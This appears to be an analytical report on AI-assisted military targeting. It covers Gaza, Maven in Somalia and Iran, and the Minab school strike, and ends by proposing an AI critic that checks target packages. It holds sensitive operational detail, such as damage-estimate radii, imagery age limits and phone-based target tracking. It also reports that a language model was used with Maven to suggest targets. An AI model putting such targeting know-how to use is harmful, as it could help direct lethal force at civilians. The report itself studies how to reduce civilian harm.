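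A limit also depends on a reasonable count of the people inside. B. said that in the first week staff did not really count the people in each house, because they could not tell who was at home. Human Rights Watch found data, apparently put online by the army by accident, that divided Gaza into 620 blocks and included population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census. The data resembled reported descriptions of a system that tracked evacuation through mobile phones and informed the choice of weapons. After a mass evacuation, a phone count could be more accurate than an old census, but Israel had cut Gaza's power lines, so the count could miss a family that was still at home if their phones had no charge.

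A related tool reportedly alerted officers when the phone of a man marked as a target reached his family home. The phone could therefore help officers mark him, find him and choose when to attack. If he had given the phone to his brother, all three steps could point to the wrong person.

### The Maven Smart System

The United States began Project Maven because people who watched drone video for hours missed things. Its engineers trained programs to detect objects such as vehicles in images and video, a technique called computer vision. Google worked on the project until protests led it to withdraw in 2018, and the US company Palantir took over. Palantir's Maven Smart System now combines data from drones, satellites, radar and written reports in one display. It helps staff detect threats, track targets and study people's routines.

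In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", which gives it long-term status in the budget. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary citing Reuters, says Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* counts more than 1,000 targets on the first day of that campaign, nearly double the scale of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003, and attributes the speed to AI systems, chiefly Maven.

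Planners can prepare targets years before a war, and an agency may have vetted some of these 1,000 long before the first aircraft took off. Reaching that total in 24 hours therefore did not require anyone to check a target every 86 seconds. It would be more useful to know how many of the targets were new and how long anyone spent on each, but neither figure is known to be public. The word "supported" is also vague, since it could mean that Maven found a building nobody had noticed, or that it mapped one that was already on file and helped to assign an aircraft.

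Louis Mosley, a Palantir executive, told the BBC in April 2026 that a human always makes the final decision, according to *Why won’t the Pentagon say if it’s using AI to blow up boats in the Caribbean?* in the newsletter theiceman. This may well be true, but it leaves open what the human examines before deciding. A commander makes the final decision whether he or she approves a list after 20 seconds or after two days of analysis.

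US officials have been less clear about AI's role in individual strikes. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said that Maven had helped identify targets for the US strikes in Iraq in February 2024. The Pentagon later acknowledged one civilian casualty from the strikes, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. When asked about AI's role, Central Command said it "did not know", according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026). If a command cannot tell which targets came from software and which came from analysts, it cannot compare their error rates.

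An earlier case shows that a program can detect an object correctly and the attack on it may still be a mistake. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men. The survivor, Barakat, lost an arm and said the three were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

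Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but this detection could not establish whether the people inside were fighters. In principle the commander still had to decide that, though with a raid under way 300 metres away, an unexpected vehicle on the screen would already have looked like a threat. The public accounts do not include what other information the commander had.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia

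The best-known attempt to measure Maven's effect on civilians is Namir Shabibi's Somalia investigation, which Airwars published as *Maven's dawn* (2026) and The Intercept as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). According to the journalist Katrina Manson, whose book on Maven Shabibi cites, the US military introduced the technology at a base in Somalia in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the investigation's figures for the two years before and after that date.

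| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier average of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The remaining 19 deaths came from a rise in the average to 0.52 per strike.

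Other things changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The government then loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. Looser rules alone could explain both the additional strikes and the higher average.

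Shabibi acknowledges these causes and does not claim that Maven produced the increase. He mainly concludes that there is no evidence that AI made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. The figures support this conclusion, but they cannot show what would have happened under the new rules without Maven. That would require knowing which strikes used it, which the US military keeps secret.

Manson reports that the software's first models detected objects with an accuracy below 30% in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%. They were trained on drone video of Somalia, so they may have done better there. Computer vision has improved enormously since 2017, but even a better detector could not be used to determine whether the people in a vehicle were farm workers.

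### How far the order is really reversed

The later checks still apply when software nominates a target. B. said that after the 20-second check, an attack was still "subject to an examination of collateral damage". The US checks also apply whether an analyst or a program first flagged the warehouse.

But the people doing those checks mostly assume the identification is correct. When analysts built the case themselves, they were also the people most likely to discover that it was weak, for example when no second source mentioned arms. If a program supplies the identification and an analyst only confirms it, nobody has to do that work. The reversal therefore matters most for identification, which the later checks already tested least.

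Many nominations also combine work by people and software. An analyst might have opened the warehouse's file four years ago, and a program might have moved it to the top of today's list because it detected trucks outside. The claim that the building stores arms would still be the analyst's, and the program would only have raised the building's priority. Reviewers should then look for errors in the old file, a point relevant to the Minab school strike in the next section. A nomination should record which parts came from a person, which came from software, and when each was added.

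An analyst can also restore the older order by treating the program's result as a tip that needs other evidence before it becomes a case, just as the informant's report did. A useful test is whether the analyst could defend the warehouse as a target without mentioning the score.

People have made this kind of mistake without software, as the Kabul strike showed. A human tip can mislead reviewers in the same way as a program's output, though a program can make such errors more numerous.

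### Better checks or emptier ones?

Supporters of these systems argue that an analyst who can search everything known about a building will make fewer mistakes. The Israeli army told the Washington Post, in a story the NZ Herald reprinted, that its tools had "minimised collateral damage and raised the accuracy of the human-led process". RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* accepts that machine learning could, in theory, help analysts combine reports and make much more accurate decisions. This is plausible, because a search that takes seconds might turn up an aid agency's lease on a warehouse, which an analyst working by hand would have missed.

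B. offered a different defence, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief and anger do affect judgement, and a program scores the thousandth person the same way as the first. By his own account, though, people under pressure to find more targets chose the threshold, so their state of mind still affected who was attacked.

Critics reply that checking loses its value when there are too many targets. The Conversation cites a Middle East Eye report in which an Israeli intelligence officer called human review of every AI-generated target "not feasible at all". +972 Magazine's sources described short checks, which RUSI says were probably due to a mix of automation bias, pressure to approve targets and fatigue. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics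 gave this warning at a hearing in Washington in September 2026.

The critics have better evidence about what happens to checks under pressure, because several people who did the checking have described it. Supporters have a reasonable theory and the assurances of armies and a manufacturer, but no published comparison of error rates. Neither side has shown how the software affected the total number of civilian deaths. In Gaza, the army reportedly widened its targets to every rank, raised the casualty limits and used unguided bombs on junior suspects, all around the time it adopted Lavender.

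The two positions are also compatible. The same program could improve the targeting of ten commanders if analysts used the time it saved to check them, and worsen the targeting of 10,000 junior members if the army used that time to attack more people. The outcome depends on how many targets a command approves per analyst, which is a staffing and policy decision.

### Verification at every stage

Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, argues that the Article 57 duty to do everything feasible to verify a target begins much earlier than the final human check. Most legal discussion of targeting software concerns how the person making that check should meet the duty. Wolf uses the reports on Lavender as an illustration, without assuming they are accurate.

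He divides the process into stages. For the warehouse, they would be:

1. deciding that enemy arms stores are lawful targets
2. choosing to search for them with a program instead of analysts alone
3. choosing the features that mark a building as an arms store
4. scoring the buildings and having a person confirm or reject each result
5. making sure that the building about to be attacked is the one on the list.

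An error at any stage can lead to an attack on civilians. Wolf argues that if the duty covered only some stages, carelessness at another could undo the careful work. His example is a force that correctly identifies a factory as a military objective, then bombs from so high that its pilots cannot distinguish it from similar civilian factories. Since the duty exists to protect civilians, it must apply wherever a precaution could reduce the risk of such a mistake. This argument is persuasive, and it means that engineers who choose the features take part in carrying out a legal duty long before anyone proposes a strike.

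The choice of features matters because most are indirect. Carrying ammunition for an armed group can make a person a lawful target. Changing phones is only a *proxy*, something that tends to accompany membership, and cannot itself make someone a lawful target. Several weak proxies together can be strong evidence of membership, but someone has to measure how strong.

Wolf's first precaution is therefore to establish how often the system marks civilians or civilian objects by mistake. A commander needs this rate to judge whether an improvement is worth the delay. Halving the error rate removes 100 mistakes from every 1,000 proposals if two in ten are wrong, but only five if one in 100 is wrong, and a long delay might then be harder to justify.

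Setting the threshold involves a similar choice. In one of Wolf's examples, people who show every chosen feature are members of the armed group 99% of the time, but only half of the real members show them all. A lower threshold finds more members but also wrongly marks more civilians as members. The law sets no percentage, so an army that attacks on the basis of a score has to choose its own threshold, and with it how much doubt to accept for thousands of people at once.

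Wolf also distinguishes two ways a person can check a result. The person can look again at the data the program used and ask whether the conclusion seems right, or can apply information the program did not have. For the warehouse, the first would be another look at the 140-day-old image, and the second would be two nights of drone surveillance. New information is usually more valuable, because nobody can realistically retrace a calculation with hundreds of features in a few minutes. The information must also bear on the likely error, which is why listening for a male voice achieved so little.

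The weak point in Wolf's argument is the word "feasible". He takes it to mean weighing the civilians a precaution would save against its military drawbacks, such as delay or missed targets. An army under attack can claim that the drawbacks of almost any precaution are too great, and outsiders rarely see the figures. But his approach makes that claim harder to defend for an army that has never measured its system's error rate, because it cannot have weighed the benefit of reducing it.

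When software proposes targets, a lawyer needs to see more than individual nominations, because reviewing them one at a time doesn't show whether the program is wrong once in 100 cases or once in five. Someone has to review the system itself, including its features, threshold and measured error rate, before the first nomination and again whenever the army lowers the threshold or moves the program to a new place.

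## Which checks failed before the strike on the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. That day, the United States attacked a neighbouring base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Anonymous officials told several news organisations that a preliminary military inquiry had found that American forces hit the school because of outdated intelligence.

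As far as has been reported, the Pentagon has not published its findings, so most of what outsiders know about the checks comes from unnamed officials, some of whom may want to shift blame to another office. The evidence about the site and the victims is stronger because satellite images, video and the names of the dead are public.

### How a school stayed on file as a military site

Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). By 2016 a fence separated them, and the school had its own entrance. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, according to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation.

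In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool that wasn't connected to the official target database, so the note never reached the people who developed and approved targets. Bloomberg reported this in June 2026. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which credits the story to the Los Angeles Times, adds that analysts reviewed the building several times but no one updated the database.

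Analysts had little reason to look at this entry often, because the base was a naval one in a provincial town. The New York Times (2026) reported that Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which focused on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China and North Korea.

### The rush for targets

In the weeks before the war, staff added hundreds of locations to the lists of potential targets, according to a Washington Post report cited in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. It is unclear whether the school was one of them or had been on a list for years.

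CNN's sources said that Pentagon leaders kept pressing junior officers for targets. According to *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a summary of CNN's report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, analysts responded by updating "high-tier" targets first. These were mobile targets, such as missile launchers and aircraft, that posed the most direct threat to US forces. When the war began, many "low-tier" entries, including the school, still relied on old information.

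### The strike

Accounts differ on when the strike began. The provincial governor put it at about 10:45 a.m., according to a Washington Post story carried by the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An injured teacher quoted by Airwars (2026) said the first missile hit at about 11:16. Staff had learned that the war had started and were calling parents to collect their children, but many parents said they had half an hour or less. A Red Crescent doctor said that after the first missile, the principal and a teacher moved a group of pupils into the prayer room, where the second missile hit. Airwars counts at least two missiles, while Iran's education ministry said there were three.

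The missiles were very probably Tomahawks, cruise missiles that the US Navy fires from ships. Video shows one hitting the neighbouring base that day, and experts judged that photographed fragments were consistent with a Tomahawk. Just Security notes that the US is the only country in the war known to operate them. But Sky News' *Senators demand Pentagon reveals outcome of Minab school strike probe* (2026) reports that President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us".

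The missiles seem to have hit the building they were aimed at. Newser, again citing the Washington Post, reports that the school building was on an American target list, categorised as a factory. Other accounts say the records described it as a naval facility. Both labels were wrong, and either would have made the school itself the target.

### Counting the dead

The Minab school taught boys on the ground floor and girls upstairs, though early reports described it as a girls' school. A UN fact-finding mission said in its first statement that most victims appeared to be schoolgirls, according to a Reuters story carried by Al-Monitor (2026). The local prosecutor later counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead.

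EconoTimes reports the UN mission's later findings in *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and Cohen gives the state media's figures in the CNN report *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

| Who made the count | Killed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| UN panel of experts, March, citing other reports | More than 160 children | Al-Monitor |
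| Washington Post, March | At least 175 | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| Iranian state media | 168 children and 14 adults (other outlets give 168 as the total) | Cohen |
| Minab's prosecutor, April | 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers | Airwars |
| Airwars, updated October | At least 157, including 123 children | Airwars |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157, including 123 children | EconoTimes |

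The later, lower counts are the most reliable. The prosecutor reduced his government's total after an investigation that used DNA tests, although Iran had no obvious reason to report a smaller number. Airwars identified all 157 people in its minimum count by name. The UN mission's matching figures may not be independent confirmation, since the two bodies could have used the same records.

### The unpublished inquiry

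Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial inquiry had found that US forces were likely responsible (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). A formal investigation began within days, led by a general from outside US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign. Members of Congress say the general submitted an initial version of the report in April and that CENTCOM has held it since.

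CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In June, the Associated Press (2026) reported that senators wanted to withhold much of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel money until Congress received the report. In July, about two dozen senators demanded that the report be finished, with an unclassified version, by 20 July, in a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026). Bloomberg reported on 15 October, citing people familiar with the matter, that officials planned to wait until after the November elections to release the report. The elections have passed, and no release has been reported.

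The Pentagon also omitted a routine review. After a notable strike, analysts normally assess the damage in three stages. The third is a full study of the imagery and other intelligence, usually by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Three sources told Cohen that the first two stages were complete within a week but that nobody had ordered the third by early July. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace it. That reason has some merit, because the agency had supplied the outdated data and would have been reviewing its own mistake. One of Cohen's sources said the two reviews could have run at the same time.

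According to the same sources, CENTCOM let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned, while other officers were still choosing targets from the same databases. The Intercept adds that the Pentagon's civilian protection centre could not investigate the strike.

### The database and the no-strike list

The 2015 rules called for a school on a military base to have its own outline and code. The Minab school had been outside the fence for about ten years, which made the case for a separate record even stronger.

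No public account establishes whether the school was on the no-strike list. It probably wasn't, or at least not under the right location. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, quotes military experts who said staff would have removed the target if anyone had identified it as a school. If the official database had only a military record for the building, checking the target against the list would have found no match, as happened with the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Reuters, however, found the school in Iranian business listings.

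Cooper told Congress in May that the investigation was complex because the school was on an active missile base. This is a poor defence of the targeting because the images show a fence and a separate entrance, and even a school inside a working base is protected while it is used as a school.

### The imagery

The New York Times reported that the imagery behind the target was seven years old, according to The Decoder. If so, it dated from about 2019, three years after the fence appeared and a year after another image showed the football pitch. Its age would then only partly explain the failure, because even a seven-year-old picture should have shown a school. Someone may have looked at it briefly and accepted the existing label. CNN's sources describe intelligence about ten years old, which could predate the fence. The two accounts may refer to different parts of the file.

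Xinhua's summary says that images from December 2025 clearly show people playing in the school yard. Any image taken that month was less than 90 days old on 28 February, so it would have met the 2015 limit for damage estimates. It is not known whether the targeting staff had those images, but asking for one was a small request, since the site was fixed and they already had its coordinates.

### The warnings that commanders bypassed

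Vetting by the intelligence agencies should have exposed the mistake, but it is optional. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone started formal vetting. A former senior intelligence official thought skipping vetting for the first day of a new campaign was unthinkable, though that opinion does not establish whether it took place.

Three unnamed sources told CNN that the platform used to develop targets repeatedly displayed warnings that intelligence on Iranian sites was badly out of date and needed to be rechecked. Both the old military database, MIDB, and its replacement, MARS, marked the entries this way. Senior commanders approved the strikes anyway, and two of the sources said the reason was "expediency".

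If this account is right, an automatic critic worked and people overruled it. Before the strike, it issued a warning based on a clear standard, the age of the information, and left the decision to the commanders. A better detector of old records would not have changed the outcome in Minab, because the existing one had already found the problem.

As far as the reports show, the warning concerned the age of the entries, not what had changed at the site. If many entries had the same mark, a commander in a hurry could easily have treated it as routine. A warning that the building had a football pitch and its own street entrance would have been much harder to dismiss. The analyst's 2019 note could have supplied something like that, but it was in a different system from the warning.

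It was reasonable for commanders to update the entries for Iranian missile launchers first, because the launchers could kill American troops within hours. That priority did not require the force to attack the remaining sites before anyone had updated their entries. A fixed building would still have been there two days later. People and equipment can leave a base once a war begins, which would justify some haste in attacking an active headquarters, but it is a weaker reason for attacking a building whose current use nobody had confirmed.

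Rechecking might also have been manageable. If 400 of the first day's 1,000 targets had warnings and each took two hours to recheck, fifty analysts could have finished in two working days. The real number of warnings is not public, and trained people may have been scarce. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said that by 2017 he could barely find people for targeting jobs. He still saw no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

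According to Albergotti, reviewers would normally look at targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seemed odd, they could ask for software to compare old and new images in detail. His sources did not know whether anyone had asked for that before the Minab strike, and reviewers with only the old file would have had little reason to ask.

### The damage estimate and the legal review

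No damage estimate for the strike is public. If the file described the building as a factory or part of a naval base, the analyst would probably not have counted any children, just as the estimate for the warehouse left out the families sleeping there.

If the building's entry had been correct, the estimate could have been fairly accurate. Iran's education ministry said the school had 264 pupils. Because the building was itself the target, the analyst would have counted everyone inside as a casualty, giving at least 264. Airwars' minimum figures are 157 dead and 95 wounded, or 252 casualties. The two totals are close partly by luck, because the actual casualties include teachers and parents, and some pupils may already have left. But the formula was adequate, and the problem was that the entry didn't identify the building as a school. A correct entry would have ended the nomination before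 anyone applied the formula.

Bloomberg reported that no civilian harm specialist assessed the site. Its sources linked this to the staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role. A specialist might have searched for schools near the base as a routine step, but with more than 1,000 targets on the first day, even a fully staffed team could have missed this one.

Albergotti reports only that lawyers usually scrutinise CENTCOM's target list. A lawyer who read that the building was a naval facility, and did not ask how old the evidence was, could have approved it as a target in good faith.

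Outside bodies have judged the strike's legality more harshly. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. That argument is strong, because checking a current image or searching the internet would have taken little effort. The UN mission went further and, according to EconoTimes, found reasonable grounds to conclude that the United States had committed a war crime by directing an attack at a civilian object.

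The war-crime finding is harder to assess because those who approved the strike apparently believed the site was military. After Kunduz, the US military held that unintentional failures did not amount to a war crime. In this case, however, the commanders reportedly went ahead despite a warning. Lawyers disagree about whether such recklessness can count as intent, so the reports of bypassed warnings could be very important in any legal proceedings.

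### The dispute over AI's part

In March most officials who spoke to reporters blamed people rather than AI. Albergotti's sources, who were former military officials and others familiar with parts of the campaign, said that the base was probably on a list CENTCOM had compiled over decades, and that the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. According to Gizmodo, officials also told the New York Times that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) grouped the Minab strike with the Kunduz and Kabul strikes.

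Bloomberg's investigation in September complicated this account. People involved in the internal review said that Maven had recommended the school site for attack on the first day. They also said that some CENTCOM staff trusted its recommendations too much. According to Erfan's summary, some had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for reasons to disqualify it. The addition suggests that staff had been relying on a check the product did not perform. It doesn't prove that the earlier version was defective, since Palantir may never have promised that check.

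These accounts are compatible. People created the military label and failed to correct it. Maven then reportedly selected the site from records containing that label, and the speed of the process left less time for someone to notice the error. A program can work as intended and still recommend a school if the database lists it as a base. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports former officials' view that such systems largely worked as programmed, but that the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

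David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human made the final decision, and Bloomberg's account also describes Maven as informing a human decision. This does little to settle the dispute, which is about what that person knew and what he or she assumed the software had already checked.

CNN's sources said the system displayed warnings that commanders ignored, while Bloomberg's said staff expected a warning from Maven that never came. These accounts could both be true if the databases marked the record as old but Maven did not carry over that mark, or if senior commanders saw the warning and the staff below them did not. Whether the remedy is to make warnings harder to override or to make sure they appear depends on what happened, which only the unpublished report is likely to settle.

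Sources also disagree about the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, which the military used with Maven. The Decoder says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest, and Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents. Nobody has publicly shown that Claude handled the file on the school.

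Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than analysts. His argument is persuasive for a program that is given current imagery and public listings and designed to look for contradictions, but much less so for one that ranks targets from the military's own records, which is closer to what Bloomberg describes.

### The failures and what was known at the time

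| Failure | Check that should have caught it | Did the information exist? | Basis for the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| The database still listed the school as a military site | Routine review of the entry, with a separate record for the school | Yes. The fence was visible by 2016, and an analyst recorded the changes in 2019 | Public images; unnamed officials for the note |
| The no-strike list produced no effective objection | Comparison with the list and a search for protected places | Yes. The school was in public business listings | Inference; its listing status is not public |
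| Staff relied on old imagery | The age limit for imagery and a fresh look at the site | Yes. Images from December 2025 showed people playing in the yard | Public images; press reports for the imagery used |
| Commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence | Vetting, or a recheck before approval | Yes. The warnings were on the targeting platform | Unnamed officials |
| The damage estimate probably left out the children | A count of people inside the target and a review by civilian harm staff | Yes, but apparently not in the target's file | Inference for the estimate; unnamed officials for the missing review |
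| Legal review did not stop the strike | Questions about the age and source of the identification | Yes, but a lawyer may have seen only the military label | Inference; no record of the review is public |
| Staff trusted Maven's recommendation too much | Independent confirmation by an analyst | Yes. A current image or an internet search could have revealed the school | Unnamed officials |

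## What an AI critic of an analyst's target package would check

The warnings on the Minab entries reportedly showed that the intelligence was old, but not that the site now had a fence, a street entrance and a football pitch. An AI critic could look for such details in an analyst's finished package.

No armed force is publicly known to use an AI critic that checks the whole target package, although several tools check parts of it. Ordinary code can do many of the checks, such as comparing dates, measuring distances and redoing arithmetic. A language model could do the checks that require reading, such as whether an informant's report supports the claim that cites it, or whether an aid agency's notice refers to the same building as the package. The limits used here come from the 2015 US rules, and those in the unpublished 2024 version may differ.

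### The package, item by item

#### Age of the imagery and sources

The program compares the age of every image, intercept and report with the limit that applies. It should count from the day the information was collected, because an assessment written last week can rest entirely on the 140-day-old image of the warehouse, and its recent date would make the package look current.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff let a joint force commander extend the 90-day limit for damage-estimate imagery to 180 days if intelligence shows no sign of change in the civilian objects nearby. The critic would therefore object, "The newest image is 140 days old. The package contains no extension of the 90-day limit and no record that anyone looked for changes." The record is important because an image's date alone doesn't show whether the building's use has changed, and staff who haven't looked for changes will also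 have seen no sign of them.

#### Conflicts between databases

The program looks for records of the same place that disagree about its name, position or use. It needs the target record, the no-strike and restricted lists, and any notes analysts keep in other tools. Matching these records can be difficult because one building may have two identification numbers or a name that analysts spell in several ways.

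For example, the food store is listed 40 metres from the warehouse, but the image shows an empty yard there. The program would flag that the two records may describe one building, since the food store's coordinates come from a low-accuracy source. It cannot determine which record is right. Agreement between databases is weak evidence, because one may have copied the other, as in Belgrade. The program can compare only the records it can access, so the 2019 note about the Minab school would have helped only if someone had connected the tool that contained it.

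#### Signs of civilian use in public sources

Business listings, maps, school directories, aid agencies' notices and social media posts can show how people use a building. An objection about the warehouse might read: "An aid agency's notice from 33 days ago offers food parcels at 'the old depot behind the fuel station'. The warehouse is the only building within 300 metres that fits this description."

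A search by name or coordinates would miss that notice, but a language model with a map could connect it to the building. The model could not verify the notice, which the enemy might have posted to protect an arms store. Finding no notice is also weak evidence, particularly where the power is out or most people have fled. Staff should run these searches on stored copies of public data, because a burst of queries about one building could reveal that a force is interested in it.

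#### Changes since the damage estimate

In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, a report from the research organisation CNA, Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) describe a damage estimate as a snapshot. They found no standard process or tool for checking whether anything had changed between the estimate and the attack. An AI critic would compare the imagery used for the estimate with the newest available and look for differences such as extra vehicles or new tents.

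Suppose a new image shows tents 90 metres from the warehouse. They are outside the 75-metre radius for people indoors but inside the 130-metre Level 3 radius that applies to tents. The objection would be: "Eleven tents have appeared 90 metres north-east of the target. The estimate omits them, and the Level 3 radius reaches them." The image does not show how many people are in the tents. Without a newer image, the program cannot make the comparison and should report that.

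#### Protected places inside or beside the outline

The program compares the target's outline and aimpoints with the no-strike list, maps and the shapes of individual buildings. It should also look for signs that one outline contains two separate places. For example, this objection would have applied to the Minab school: "The outline includes a smaller building behind a wall, with its own gate. That building has no separate record."

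Under the 2015 rules, a protected place inside a military site may have the same identification number as the site and differ only in its code, suffix and name. A program that matches records by number alone could merge a school with the base around it. Even with correct matching, overhead imagery won't show a clinic on the ground floor of an ordinary apartment block. A wall is only a hint that the buildings on either side are separate, since the same organisation may use both.

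#### Support for the identification, and other explanations

Checking the target's identification is probably the most valuable check, because existing reviews test it least. Lewis and Ilachinski report that forces had mistaken civilians for a military target in about half of the civilian harm incidents analysed in Afghanistan.

The program examines the source the analyst cites for each claim in the package: "Only the informant mentions rockets. The image shows closed crates, and the caller mentions 'goods'. A food aid store would fit all of this except the informant's word." Like a red team, it then suggests an observation that would help distinguish a rocket store from an aid store. If the building is an aid store, families should be collecting parcels there in the morning.

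The program should also list any signs of innocence that the analysts left out. Lewis and Ilachinski point out that US analysts take account of visits to suspected enemy locations but have no matching process for visits that suggest someone is not a threat. The driver in Kabul reportedly stopped at an aid organisation's offices on the day of the strike.

A language model can invent an innocent explanation for almost any building, and neither the model nor the analyst can inspect the contents of the crates. An alternative explanation should therefore count only if it accounts for all the evidence and comes with a way to test it.

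#### Function codes and dual use

The program compares the code in the target's record with the written description, the imagery and any earlier codes. Its output might read, "The code is for ammunition storage, but the package mentions a shop at the front. The record has no dual-use remark, and the damage estimate has no line for people inside." If the dual-use remark is missing, the casualty count can leave out the shop's customers.

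The program can show evidence of two uses, but probably not how much of the building each takes up. It also needs access to deleted records, since analysts may have removed the civilian entry after 12 months of military use.

#### Errors in the damage estimate

Ordinary code can repeat the calculation and check that its inputs match the current plan. If planners have since changed the bomb, the fuse or the aimpoint, the estimate no longer applies. A target with several aimpoints normally takes the highest level found at any of them, so a package that reports only the aimpoint with the lowest level understates the risk.

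Mistaken assumptions are harder to find, because recalculating an estimate cannot show how many people are actually in a building. A critic might write, "The estimate uses the standard population density for the apartment block. A report elsewhere in the package describes families from the next town moving in with relatives." The critic should also check how the analyst counted human shields. The 2015 rules leave out of the count people who deliberately volunteer to shield a target, but include those whose status is unknown. If an analyst has left people out on this ground, the package should contain evidence that they volunteered.

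#### Conflicts with the rules of engagement

The program also compares the plan with the orders that govern it, including who may approve the strike, any casualty threshold and any limits on the restricted target list. If the warehouse's entry on that list forbids strikes while the clinic is open, the program might report, "The plan sets the attack for 10:30, but the clinic is open from 08:00 to 16:00. The damage estimate permits only a day attack, which leaves sunrise to 08:00 and 16:00 to sunset."

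The program may not have a record of an oral order or a change made that morning, so it should cite the paragraph it used and let a lawyer correct it. It should not rule on whether the expected harm is excessive, because a busy commander might adopt its answer.

### Tools that already exist

Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, offers some of these checks. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes Palantir's Collateral Concern Check, which searches a circle around a proposed target for places such as schools, hospitals and housing. The customer chooses the radius, the data sources and how many times to run the search during targeting, but every search includes the no-strike list. Around the warehouse, a 100-metre search could find the apartment block but miss the clinic, while a 150-metre search could find both if one of the chosen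 sources lists them.

Because the no-strike list can be out of date, Palantir sees potential in adding phone locations, recent photographs and material from aid groups. Much of this is documents, videos and posts, which are hard to search by hand in the time available. Palantir's Target Workbench, a program the US Air Force uses to manage targets, has optional AI tools that scan such material for signs of civilians, including people passing through. A user confirms or rejects each finding, and later Collateral Concern Checks can include the confirmed ones. If a hurried analyst rejects the aid agency's notice about the warehouse, later checks may miss it.

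Palantir's *Target Workbench* (2023), a sales brochure, also advertises warnings about how quickly intelligence goes out of date. These tools therefore cover much of the search for protected places and part of the check on the age of the intelligence. The public descriptions do not mention a test of whether the evidence supports the identification. After the Minab strike, Palantir added a function that looks for reasons to disqualify a target. This function may include such a test, but public accounts give few details.

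A command could probably build some of the missing checks itself. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Its language-model tools let users analyse documents they upload and build new functions without writing code. In *V-2 Rockets, Teslas, and Iran*, the commentator Van Roo sketches an automated search for outdated information in the Minab package. Such a search would improve on the warnings that commanders reportedly bypassed only if it showed what had changed at the school.

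### What became of CNA's 2022 proposals

Lewis and Ilachinski drew on CNA's analysis of about 2,000 incidents of civilian harm. They suggested starting with four uses of AI:

- **People entering the area.** An alert would tell the crew that someone had come near the target. Drone operators often zoom in just before an attack and can miss people approaching from outside the picture.
- **Changes since the estimate.** Software would compare the imagery used for the damage estimate with newer imagery.
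- **Swapped targets.** An alert would tell a surveillance team that the vehicle it was following was no longer the one it had identified.
- **Protected symbols.** Software would recognise a red cross or red crescent that the crew had missed.

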